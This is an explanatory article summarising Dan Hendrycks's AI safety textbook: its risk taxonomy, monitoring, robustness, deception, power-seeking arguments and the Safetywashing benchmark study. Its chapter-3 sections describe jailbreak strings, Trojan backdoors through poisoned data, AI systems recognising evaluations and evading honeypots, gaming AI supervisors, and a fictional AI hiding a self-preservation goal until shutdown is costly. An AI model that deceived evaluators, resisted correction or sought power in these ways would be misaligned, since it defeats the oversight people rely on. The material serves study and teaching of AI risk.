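# The Center for AI Safety textbook "Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society"

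## The book, its origins and its plan

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks, is a textbook on the large-scale dangers of artificial intelligence and the technical, organizational and political ways to reduce them. Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety. CRC Press, part of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, released the print edition at the end of 2024 with a 2025 copyright date.

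The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022 to research AI safety, train newcomers to the field and argue for it in public. It became widely known in May 2023, when hundreds of professors and several heads of AI companies signed its one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

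The full text went online well before the printed copies. The Center for AI Safety announced it in spring 2024, together with a free course based on it, in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). In November Hendrycks posted a 603-page version on arXiv, a public server for research papers. He also keeps the text free to read on the book's website, which has videos, slides, quizzes and some appendices that did not fit into print. There is an audiobook on Spotify. The open-access edition has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0), which lets anyone copy and share the text non-commercially with credit, but not distribute altered versions. A lecturer can therefore give whole chapters to a class for free, but would need permission to distribute a rewritten or translated version.

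CRC Press aims the book at upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates in courses on AI safety, ethics, policy and social impact. Hendrycks has a wider public in mind, and tells readers in the preface that they need no background in AI or philosophy, can follow the main points without the few formulas, and can choose which chapters to read. He is the only named author, but he credits 27 people with major contributions to individual chapters, nine of them to the chapter on governance. He explains that writing the book alone would have taken him several years, too long for a subject he considers urgent.

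### Terms and aims

Three terms recur throughout. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of whole societies, up to human extinction. Hendrycks calls such a risk *existential* if humanity could not recover from the catastrophe, as with extinction or a permanent dystopia. A *sociotechnical* analysis covers a technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it.

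An accident that Hendrycks recounts in chapter 1 illustrates the last term. Researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. A purely technical analysis would cover the reward and the training method, while a sociotechnical one would also cover who reviews code changes and why nobody stopped the run until morning.

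Hendrycks explains the textbook's approach in the preface. Most people, he writes, think about AI risk through "largely implicit conceptual models", which shape how they respond to it. Someone who pictures a machine turning on its makers will look for a fix in the machine's design, while someone who pictures an arms race will look for a treaty, and neither may notice the assumption they have made. Hendrycks wants to replace such assumptions with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology, the study of complex systems, philosophy and other fields that, he says, no single text on AI risk had yet combined. He prefers frameworks general enough to apply to a person, a company, a state or an AI system, partly because he hopes they will remain useful as the technology changes. He leaves most present-day harms to other authors and concentrates on new, large and sometimes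 irreversible ones.

The plan relies heavily on its frameworks being "time-tested," but they were tested in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants, which leaves open whether the lessons carry over to machine learning. Hendrycks himself had given a reason for doubt three years earlier, when he and his co-authors pointed out that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software and predicted that methods for software would not carry over to machine learning either. Chapter 1 is more mildly cautious. It presents organizations that run aircraft carriers or air traffic control with few disasters as a source of good practices, but ones that AI developers would have to go beyond. The borrowed frameworks are therefore best read as starting points whose fit the reader has to check case by case.

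### Where the frameworks came from

That earlier warning comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine-learning researchers who cared about safety but did not know which problems to take up. It sorts the work into four areas. *Robustness* is the ability to withstand attacks and extreme events. *Monitoring* means detecting misuse and unexpected model behaviour. *Alignment* here means building models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values. *Systemic safety* means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks or bad decisions by the institutions in charge. Chapter 3 of the textbook is organized under the same four headings.

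An argument in the agenda also explains why alignment has a limited place in the later book. Even if researchers gave a system the right objective, a rare event could make it generalize wrongly and pursue another goal, or an attacker could take over the ordinary software it runs on. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that safety needs all four kinds of research, and drew them as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice covers. They already saw competition as a cause of accidents and cited Boeing's 737 MAX as an example. The company took shortcuts to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people. They called policy work integral to safety but kept to technical problems because they expected most readers to be technical researchers.

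A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) added the engineering vocabulary in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They complained that writing on existential risk from AI lacked a grounded discussion of risk and relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". The preface's later complaint about implicit models is a broader version of this one, with the same remedy. The 2022 paper brought in a measure of reliability, a list of safe design principles, an equation that splits a risk into factors, and the view from systems safety that accidents seldom have one root cause. On that view, safety is a property of a whole sociotechnical system, and a tired operator or a badly paid safety team may matter as much as a faulty part.

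If causes are diffuse, it follows that researchers should not have to show that their work prevents one particular failure. Work that makes safety features cheaper or improves a laboratory's habits also counts. Because almost any work could be said to help indirectly, Hendrycks and Mazeika added a second requirement, that research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. A method that makes a model somewhat safer only by making it more capable overall does not meet this requirement. Both ideas return in the textbook, as does a division of risks by scope, from the single AI system to the organization that runs it to society at large. This division resembles the textbook's order from chapter 3 onward.

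The Center's online course Introduction to ML Safety (2022) turned this material into lectures, with safety engineering placed before the four research areas. The course still required knowledge of deep learning, which the textbook does not. The last major source was An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. The textbook takes its division into four sources of risk from this paper, and chapter 1 is a revised version of it. Hendrycks credits the same two colleagues for that chapter. The pages on evolutionary pressure draw on another of his 2023 papers, Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans.

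Some of the examples changed between the 2021 text and the textbook. To show how people game a target, the 2021 text used a bounty on cobras in Delhi, adding "as the story goes". The textbook uses a bounty on rat tails in Hanoi in 1902, where residents cut off the tails and let the rats live. Both use the example of a boat in a video game that caught fire while collecting points instead of finishing the race.

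### Four sources of catastrophic risk

Chapter 1 groups the dangers of AI by cause. Hendrycks names four sources of risk: *malicious use*, where someone intends harm; an *AI race*, where competition pushes people to deploy AI unsafely even though nobody benefits in the end; *organizational risks*, which are accidents arising from complex systems and the organizations that build them; and *rogue AIs*, which escape human control and pursue goals against human interests. Their causes are, respectively, intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal to the AI. He adds short fictional scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. The AI systems he uses as evidence date from 2023 or earlier.

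The scenario for malicious use begins with a biotechnology company that gives approved researchers access to a model for designing cures. Within weeks the whole model leaks. An extremist group that has tried for years to make a virus but lacked the expertise uses the model to get a design, instructions for producing it in quantity and advice on getting around legal controls. The virus spreads unnoticed during a long incubation period and kills millions.

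This concern depends partly on how many groups have the technology. When many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious one determines the outcome for everyone. If thirty groups each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to release such a model, the chance of at least one release would be 79 percent. Hendrycks cites an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and expects AI assistants to multiply that figure. He also reports a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery system so that it sought toxicity, and got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. That experiment covered only the design of chemicals, not pathogens. The scenario also requires a model that can guide inexperienced people through production and release, which is harder to show. Under malicious use, Hendrycks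 also includes a danger in the obvious countermeasure, since governments that keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands and watch everyone else could make a totalitarian regime permanent.

To illustrate the AI race, he imagines armies that let AI systems advise on strategy, find the advice better than their own, and begin to fear a surprise attack too fast for human officers to answer. Each side would prefer less automation, but neither trusts the other to hold back, so both give their AI systems the power to retaliate. One side's system then detects an attack that is not happening and strikes back, the other side's system responds, and the war is over before anyone knows how it began. He pairs the story with a real precedent from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

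Why would sensible leaders take such a chance? Hendrycks offers an example in which an automated weapons programme brings a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, perhaps extinction, while holding back brings a 99 percent risk of losing a war. Let *E* stand for how bad a leader considers extinction and *D* for how bad defeat. If automation removed the risk of defeat entirely, the leader would choose it whenever

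0.10 × *E* < 0.99 × *D*,

that is, whenever extinction seemed less than about ten times as bad as defeat. People who regard a war as a struggle for survival may well feel that way. But the rival can do the same sum. If both automate, neither keeps the advantage that justified the risk, and the risk remains. The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them; a leader who thought extinction a hundred times worse than defeat would refuse. Still, the example shows how a disaster could come about without malice or stupidity on either side. Companies face a similar pressure to ship products early and to replace staff with AI, and a second scenario follows that path to an economy which no human being can steer any longer. Hendrycks considers failure to stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

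He argues that organizational risks would remain even if nobody were racing and nobody meant harm. His evidence is a series of disasters that happened under little outside competition, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl, both in 1986. But organizational risks are harder to separate from competitive pressure than he suggests. By his own account, NASA lost Challenger because it put the pace of launches ahead of safety, so it was under schedule pressure even though the space race with the Soviet Union had faded.

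The fictional case has the same difficulty. A company hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy a regulation. The officer warns that the next model could help criminals break into critical systems, but the other executives reply that competitors do far less. After the release, a hacker gets alarmingly far into a bank's network. The company patches that one weakness and trains a bigger model. The officer resigns but can't speak out because of a non-disparagement agreement. A month after the bigger model's release, terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Weak safety culture is the main cause here, but the executives' excuse comes from the AI race, and malicious users carry out the theft.

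Only the fourth source is specific to AI, and Hendrycks says that its mechanisms are more speculative than the rest. He discusses four: *proxy gaming*, in which a system scores well on a measurable proxy for a goal without achieving the goal; drift in a system's goals over time; seeking power as a means to other ends; and deception. In the scenario, a company trains a system on long, open-ended tasks until it understands that it is an AI in training. The company tests it for bias, for taking more power than a task needs and for general misbehaviour, and retrains it until it passes. The system learns to pass the tests but keeps a goal of self-preservation. It behaves helpfully while users come to depend on it, then changes its conduct once shutting it down would be too disruptive. The precedents are only partial. Volkswagen's engine software lowered emissions only under test conditions, but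 engineers had written it to do so. A robot hand learned to appear on camera to be grasping a ball by hovering between the ball and the lens, but it had no plan beyond that.

### How the sources connect

These overlaps lead to the chapter's central argument, that one source of risk can feed another. Hendrycks gives three examples. In the first, a company in a race cuts spending on information security, a model leaks, and a malicious group obtains it. In the second, a race and a weak safety culture together lead researchers to mistake gains in general capability for gains in safety. More capable models then arrive sooner and rivals speed up in response, which leaves less time to learn how to control the models. In the third, military competition puts more powerful weapons under AI systems that people control poorly, which makes any loss of control deadlier. AI may also worsen existing problems,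 such as disinformation or unequal power, until they become irreversible.

He concludes from this that efforts to prevent existential catastrophe, which used to focus on targeted work like technical AI control, should now include broad interventions such as safety regulation, better-run organizations, and cooperation between states.

The examples support the claim that the sources interact, but they are hypothetical, and Hendrycks does not estimate how strong any link is. They therefore cannot show how to divide money and talent between broad and targeted work. A researcher who puts alignment first could point out that two of the three chains end in a loss of control, which a reliable method of control would prevent whatever happened earlier. Hendrycks's second example provides an answer, since races shorten the time in which anyone could find such a method, and careless organizations may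 not use it. The disagreement is then about whether a technical solution could come soon enough, and be cheap enough, for hurried developers to adopt it.

Other classifications give races and organizations less prominence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use closely matches Hendrycks's first source. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, which is his fourth source. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, follow from wide use of AI even when each system works as intended. Hendrycks treats much of this under the AI race, because he sees competition as the force that drives automation. The report has no separate group for competition or poor organization. A government can use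 the report's three groups directly to decide which harms to prepare for, but Hendrycks's four sources are more useful for deciding where to intervene. However, one event can belong under several of his headings, as the story of the risk officer does.

### The plan of the book

In the preface, Hendrycks links each source of risk to a later chapter, but warns that the match is loose because many of the frameworks apply to all four sources. At the end of chapter 1, he says that the chapter on complex systems also addresses organizational risks, and that the choice of values for AI systems can raise or lower many of the risks. Chapter 2 provides the technical background for readers new to the subject.

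| Part | Chapter | Main subjects | Related source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | The four sources, with scenarios | All four |
| | 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | Machine learning, deep learning, scaling laws | Background |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | Monitoring, robustness, alignment, systemic safety | Rogue AIs |
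| | 4. Safety Engineering | Risk equations, safe design, accident models, rare extreme events | Organizational risks |
| | 5. Complex Systems | Systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts | Organizational risks |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | Law, fairness, wellbeing, moral uncertainty | Cuts across all four |
| | 7. Collective Action Problems | Game theory, cooperation, conflict, evolutionary pressure | AI race |
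| | 8. Governance | Corporate, national and international rules; control of computing power | Malicious use |

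## How the book treats the safety of a single AI system

Chapter 3 covers the dangers of a single AI system, apart from those created by rival developers or careless organizations. Hendrycks divides the subject into monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, the four headings of his 2021 research agenda. For most topics he describes a failure, explains how it happens and names research that might help.

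He often ends a topic with a *tail risk*, a rare and extreme version of an ordinary fault. For example, models often pick up skills nobody planned, and the matching tail risk is that a model picks up a goal nobody planned. Monitoring and robustness have one tail risk each, and alignment has two. This arrangement makes catastrophic scenarios easier to take seriously, because each is an extreme version of something engineers have already seen. But readers can easily mistake evidence for the ordinary fault for evidence of the extreme one. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race shows that measurable targets can go wrong, but it is weak evidence that a future system would resist correction.

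### Monitoring

Programmers write most conventional software, whereas a deep learning model learns how to turn inputs into outputs. Its developers can read every number inside it but can't use those numbers to explain its outputs, so they can't reliably predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar input. Hendrycks reviews four ways to make models more transparent and finds fault with most of them.

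The simplest way to learn how a model reached an answer is to ask it to explain itself. The explanation may be a *confabulation*, a plausible story that does not reflect the real process. Researchers once fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a), and it learned to pick (a) every time. When they then gave it questions with other correct answers, it wrote plausible arguments for (a) without mentioning this learned pattern. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, can also mislead. Many of them look much the same for a trained model and a random, untrained one, so they can't be showing how the trained model works.

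*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to reverse-engineer a model starting from its small parts. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of internal activity that match a recognizable property of the input, such as "this is in Paris", and then for *circuits*, the computations that link earlier features to later ones. They traced how one language model completes a phrase like "John gave a drink to" with the name of someone mentioned earlier. Hendrycks doubts that this approach will explain a whole model, since even understanding each of a trillion neurons might not be enough.

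*Representation engineering* starts with a concept, such as honesty, rather than with individual circuits. Researchers prompt a model to play an honest person and then a dishonest one, and record how its internal activity differs. They can use the difference to detect lying, or adjust the activity to push the model towards honesty. The method offers less understanding than a full map of circuits would, but researchers can use it without such a map.

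Monitoring is harder still because new abilities can appear suddenly. AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, learned concepts such as the value of pieces in a short burst around its 32,000th training step. A model's average error gives little warning of these jumps, because it falls smoothly as many skills develop at different times. Systems trained by reward can also develop long strategies. In a hide-and-seek game, OpenAI's agents were rewarded only for seeing the other team or staying out of its sight. They learned to build forts from boxes, then to break in using ramps, then to lock the ramps away, and then to ride across the arena on a box by exploiting a quirk in the simulated physics.

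The tail risk here is that an AI system develops an emergent goal, and Hendrycks gives two ways this might happen. First, training searches for a model that performs well, and it may find one that itself searches for solutions, which researchers call a *mesa-optimizer*. A model trained on mazes might learn a fixed rule, such as following the right-hand wall, or it might learn a general method for solving mazes, with a goal of its own. Its success in training shows only that this goal worked well there, and many different goals could have done so.

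The other way is *intrinsification*, in which something useful as a means becomes an end. For example, a child might join the Cub Scouts for the activities and come to value the pack itself. Reward also reinforces behaviour in AI systems, so a system might come to value the conditions that regularly precede its rewards. The book's examples are all human, and it applies the idea to AI by analogy.

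Hendrycks's proposed remedies are tests for hazardous abilities and anomaly detectors that flag unusual behaviour for a person to review. Both can make a system seem safer than it is. He suggests that researchers hide functions in a model to check whether the tests find them, and warns that people start ignoring a detector that raises too many false alarms.

### Robustness

A machine learning system needs a numerical target, but many things people care about are hard to measure, so designers choose a proxy, which the system may then game. Hendrycks gives the example of an American healthcare algorithm that assessed 200 million people and used past spending on similar patients to estimate how ill someone was. Black patients had historically received less care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were and assigned them half as much care as equally sick patients from groups without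 this disadvantage.

Hendrycks explains proxy gaming in terms of *optimization pressure*, the total effort that goes into raising a score. Under light pressure, the proxy and the goal improve together, as when the boat learned to steer by collecting points. As pressure grows, the easiest remaining ways to raise the score may not serve the goal. This is *Goodhart's law*, which people often shorten to the claim that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Hendrycks thinks the short version is misleading because some proxies withstand much more pressure than others.

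Designers can't choose a perfect proxy. Simple measures leave out things that matter, as YouTube found when its reliance on watch time encouraged misleading titles and extreme videos. Supervisors have limited time and a limited view, so the robot hand from chapter 1 fooled people who saw it through one camera. A fixed measure also becomes less reliable as people or machines adapt to it. Designers can add measures, give supervisors more information and keep revising the target, but some error will remain.

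An attacker can exploit such errors deliberately. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model go wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with imperceptible changes that lead a classifier to label it guacamole. Hendrycks shows why this works with a classifier simple enough to calculate by hand. It multiplies each of ten input numbers by a weight of +1 or −1, adds up the results to get a score *z*, and converts the score into the probability that the input belongs to class A:

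P(A) = e^*z* / (1 + e^*z*).

The original input has a score of −3, which gives a probability of 5 percent. The attacker may move each number by 0.5. The attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, which adds 0.5 to the score for each of the ten numbers. The new score is −3 + (10 × 0.5) = 2, and the probability rises to 88 percent. If there were only one number to alter, the same change would lower a probability of 88 percent only to 82. The attacker can therefore shift the score more when there are more inputs. With 10,000 numbers and the same kind of weights, changing each by 0.0005 would shift the score by the same 5 points, which helps to explain how the altered cat can still look like a cat.

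Language models have the same weakness. Researchers have built programs that automatically find strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Some of these strings also worked on models the researchers had not used to develop them. The main defence, *adversarial training*, adds such attacks to the training data. According to Hendrycks, researchers using this method usually assume unrealistically simple attackers, the method often harms performance elsewhere, and progress has been slow.

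In a *Trojan* attack, the attacker tampers with the model during training. A face-recognition system might work normally except that it always lets anyone wearing a certain item of clothing into the building. Developers train on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, so an attacker may only need to post a few carefully designed files and wait for someone to collect them. Researchers practise detection by having one person plant a Trojan and another look for it.

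The tail risk for robustness arises when AI systems supervise other AI systems. People may be too slow to check everything advanced systems do, so they may hand over much of the training and monitoring to other models. Each supervising model is then a proxy that the supervised system can game or attack. Hendrycks does not know whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, but past research on adversarial examples suggests the attackers will.

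### Deception

Hendrycks divides alignment into *control*, which means influencing what a system tends to do, and *machine ethics*, which concerns the values it should follow and is covered mostly in chapter 6. Deception is one of the main obstacles to control. He defines it broadly as any process by which an AI system causes a person to believe something false. A chatbot that gives an outdated petrol price meets this definition. Cicero, a system that played the strategy game Diplomacy against people who did not know it was an AI, also met it when it explained a ten-minute absence by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. It was probably imitating messages in its training data. A system trained to play the board game Stratego learned to bluff because bluffing wins games. More capable models may make fewer imitative errors, but their strategic deception would be harder to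 catch.

A system that misleads its evaluators just to get a high score is gaming a proxy. In *deceptive alignment*, the tail risk, the system seeks the high score to serve a hidden goal. The system must have a goal that conflicts with what people want and is long-term enough to make waiting worthwhile. It must also understand that people are evaluating it, and that it will have more freedom to pursue the goal after deployment or once supervision relaxes. Hendrycks calls the sudden change of conduct that might follow, as in chapter 1's rogue-AI scenario, a *treacherous turn*.

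Ordinary tests are a poor defence against deception, since honest and deceptive systems would both behave well in them. Testers can set up a *honeypot*, a situation that appears unmonitored, but a sufficiently capable system would recognize the trap. Hendrycks is more hopeful about examining a model's internal processes, which would be much harder for it to disguise. He also recommends Trojan detection as practice for detecting deception, because people who plant Trojans try hard to hide them.

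He treated awareness of being tested largely as a future development, but researchers have since observed it. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3 Opus had spontaneously reasoned about being in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites that case and a 2025 finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who showed transcripts of evaluations to a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It correctly identified alignment tests and often understood their precise purpose. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability as common among the most advanced language models and introduces a benchmark to measure how reliably models recognize a test and which tests are easiest to recognize.

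This evidence supports the view that AI systems can meet one condition for deceptive alignment, which is being able to tell when people are evaluating them. A model may recognize a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so this ability does not by itself show that the model has a hidden goal, let alone a plan to act on one later. Its more immediate effect is to make honeypots and other behavioural tests less reliable. Li and colleagues point out that current safety frameworks rely on evaluations, whose results are no longer valid if models behave differently in use.

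### Two arguments about power

The second tail risk under alignment is a system that gains power and uses it to resist correction. Hendrycks prefers to measure power by the effect an agent is likely to have, as well as by what it could do. He defines the *prospective power* of an agent that follows policy π from state *s* as

Power(π, *s*) = E[ Σ γ^*t* |*I*(*s_t*)| ].

Here *I*(*s_t*) is the agent's impact at step *t* on something people care about, such as money or wellbeing. The factor γ sets how much later effects count, and E is the average over the ways events might unfold. If two agents have equal resources, the one that seldom acts has less power. The formula does not distinguish good impacts from bad ones, so a very helpful system can have as much power as a very harmful one.

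The most direct route to a power-seeking AI is for someone to ask for one, perhaps by telling it to earn as much money as possible. Section 3.4.6 sets out how a system might seek power without such an instruction:

1. An agent with a final goal adopts subgoals that help it reach that goal.
2. Some subgoals, such as getting money, gaining influence and staying in operation, help with almost any final goal.
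3. Agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to adopt the same subgoals.
4. These subgoals are forms of power, so a capable AI system may seek power even if its designers gave it a harmless goal.

A robot that has to make coffee can't make it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Hendrycks then raises the main objection to this reasoning. If power means the ability to achieve many goals, it is useful by definition, but that doesn't make it worth what it takes to get. A robot that has to fetch milk quickly would lose time by going into politics first. Other agents may retaliate against one that grows too strong, and an agent's own values may rule out the necessary means. Shutting down can also serve the goal, as when a system that guards a database switches off its own server to stop an intruder.

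A narrower version of the argument still holds. Seeking power makes sense when the goal is ambitious and distant enough to justify the effort, and when the attempt is unlikely to provoke punishment. Making as much money as possible over many years meets these conditions much better than fetching milk, and Hendrycks expects developers to build systems for such open-ended tasks because they are valuable. How far a system would seek power then depends on the goals and restraints people give it.

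Section 3.4.7 looks for pressure in the system's surroundings. It borrows from *structural realism*, a theory of international relations in which states compete for power because no authority above them will protect them. Hendrycks argues that AI systems would be in a similar position under five conditions:

1. They put their own survival first.
2. No higher authority protects them.
3. Others can harm them.
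4. They act rationally and care about the long term.
5. They can't be certain of others' intentions.

Such systems would need strength to be safe, whatever else they valued. Selection among competing AI systems, a subject of chapter 7, supports only the first condition of this argument, because it would make systems that preserve themselves more common. That support matters because the other reason to expect self-preservation is the argument in section 3.4.6, which Hendrycks has just narrowed.

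One objection to the comparison with states is that most AI systems run on computers that belong to someone, in countries with laws and police, so the second condition does not normally hold. Hendrycks responds with cases where it might. A system could operate outside anyone's control or work for criminals, who can't ask the police for help. A war or a lethal pandemic could destroy the institutions that usually give protection. He also mentions systems that advise political leaders or help to run armies, but these would mainly gather power for a government, which is closer to people using AI to gain power.

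Even where all five conditions hold, an agent may want only enough power to be safe. Structural realists disagree about this. Kenneth Waltz held that a state that tries to dominate provokes others to punish it, while John Mearsheimer thought that gaining as much power as possible made strategic sense. Hendrycks treats the conditions as things to change. Better transparency could let AI systems verify one another's intentions, better control could let them make credible promises not to attack, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make aggression less rewarding.

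The tail risk is a misaligned system that gains power. Unlike most hazards, such a system could anticipate and oppose efforts to remove it, and it would become harder to contain as it grew more capable.

### Control and systemic safety

The book spends only about two pages on techniques for controlling a model. The best known is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to score well with the second. RLHF changes how a model tends to respond but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Hendrycks therefore also discusses *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge, such as the parts of virology that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model without that knowledge could not reveal it even to a user who got past its safety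 training. He warns that a little extra training might restore the knowledge, and that researchers still need to learn what they can remove without making the model less useful for harmless work.

Work on systemic safety assumes that some dangerous uses of AI will happen anyway. AI can make it easier to attack infrastructure like the Colonial oil pipeline, where a ransomware attack in 2021 caused petrol shortages in the eastern United States. AI can also find and repair the weaknesses attackers would exploit. Companies that make DNA to order could use it to screen for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies could use it to look for new diseases in wastewater. Hendrycks also suggests automatic fact-checking, marks that identify AI-generated content, and forecasting tools for political leaders. He concedes that physical measures such as better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment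 might be more useful than any software.

### Safety without added capabilities

The remedies in chapter 3 can also make AI systems more capable. Researchers developed RLHF to make models safer, but it also made them better at many tasks, which may have hastened other dangers. Hendrycks calls such side effects *general capabilities externalities*, and argues in section 3.6 that safety researchers should avoid them. Showing that a project reduces one hazard is not enough, because greater general ability also reduces some hazards while making others worse. A better planner makes fewer mistakes but may also be better at deceiving people. Hendrycks therefore repeats the requirement from his 2022 paper with Mazeika that researchers measure how their work affects both safety and capabilities.

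*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a proposal for a research programme, made minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars, meaning that safety research should advance general capabilities as little as possible. It argued that a large community could not safely take up work that advanced capabilities. To show that safety can improve without capabilities advancing, Hendrycks cites years of work that made image classifiers more resistant to attack but not more accurate. He adds that research on transparency, anomaly detection and Trojan detection has historically left general capabilities unchanged.

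Hendrycks's group soon ran a large-scale test of a related question, whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. He contributed the idea and co-authored the resulting paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety, which a developer can do by training a bigger model and reporting its higher score on a benchmark that mostly measures capability.

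The researchers studied 27 base models, which have had only general training, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They combined each model's results on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capabilities score. They did this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that best separates the models. For chat models, this score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in results. The researchers adjusted the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each benchmark and their ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

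| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether evaluators like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Questions for experiments on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Older text designed to fool models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
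| Avoiding social bias in ambiguous cases | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

Capabilities tests correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so several of these safety benchmarks track general capability as closely as an ordinary capabilities test does. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for about half of the benchmarks they examined. Small differences in design changed the correlation greatly. For example, two common measures of *calibration* (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations of 95.5 and 20.1 percent with accuracy in chat models. The researchers concluded that verbal arguments poorly predict which problems will disappear as models improve, and that creators of new safety benchmarks should report the benchmarks'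 correlation with capabilities.

Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research, a stronger claim than their results support. MT-Bench measures whether an evaluator likes a chatbot's answers and was not built to find a hidden goal. They acknowledge that current alignment benchmarks may miss the cases that matter most for safety.

The study supports section 3.6 only indirectly. Hendrycks's rule is about whether safety research raises capabilities, but the study measures whether more capable models get better safety scores. A high correlation suggests that a problem may shrink as models improve, but it doesn't suggest that research on the problem raises capabilities. The study also leaves out transparency, anomaly detection and Trojans, which Hendrycks gives as examples of research with little effect on capabilities. The results on resistance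 to attack support him for newer jailbreaks but count against him for older text benchmarks.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the findings on an online forum and drew some pointed replies. A reader called shash42 objected that the correlations describe past models more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together. If developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the strongly negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations do not show cause and effect and might not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical starting point. He suggested comparing only models trained with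 similar methods.

Another reader, nostalgebraist, argued that the size of the change matters more than the correlation. If a benchmark ranks models exactly by capability but their scores are almost equal, nobody can use it to advertise a big advance in safety. The author largely accepted this point.

Other critics reject the rule itself. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers speeding up abilities that might help safety more than they harm it, such as reasoning about philosophical questions with no known correct answers. A method that made models much more honest and slightly more useful could also be well worth having despite the side effect, and giving it up might delay dangerous systems very little. However, a strict rule is easier to enforce, because researchers under commercial pressure can usually find a safety reason for work they wanted to do anyway.

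## Risk equations, reliability and safe design

Chapter 4 covers safety engineering, the discipline that analyses and reduces accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Hendrycks treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, but warns against directly copying another technology's safety measures.

The textbook defines a *failure mode* as a specific way for a system to fail, such as an AI system pursuing the wrong goal. A *hazard* is a source of danger, and a *threat* is a hazard with malicious intent, such as someone who contaminates training data. A hazard does not always create a risk. A shark, for instance, poses none if nobody goes into the water.

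### The risk equations

The classic equation multiplies the probability of each hazard *h* causing an accident by the severity of that accident, then adds up the results for all of a system's hazards:

Risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*).

Risk depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a volcano that often erupts in an empty region poses little risk, as does a dormant one beside a city. Similarly, a demonstration that a model could seize control of a power grid is evidence of how severe the harm could be, but it doesn't establish how likely the model is to try. Hendrycks would rather researchers talked about reducing risk than about "solving the alignment problem", because risk never falls to zero in practice. He gives a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01 percent per century as an example of a sensible target.

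A more detailed version, the disaster risk equation, adds two terms for the people in danger:

Risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*).

On a slippery floor, exposure depends on how many people cross it and how long it stays wet. Probability is the chance that someone who crosses will slip. Severity depends on how hard the floor is, and vulnerability on how easily the person's bones break.

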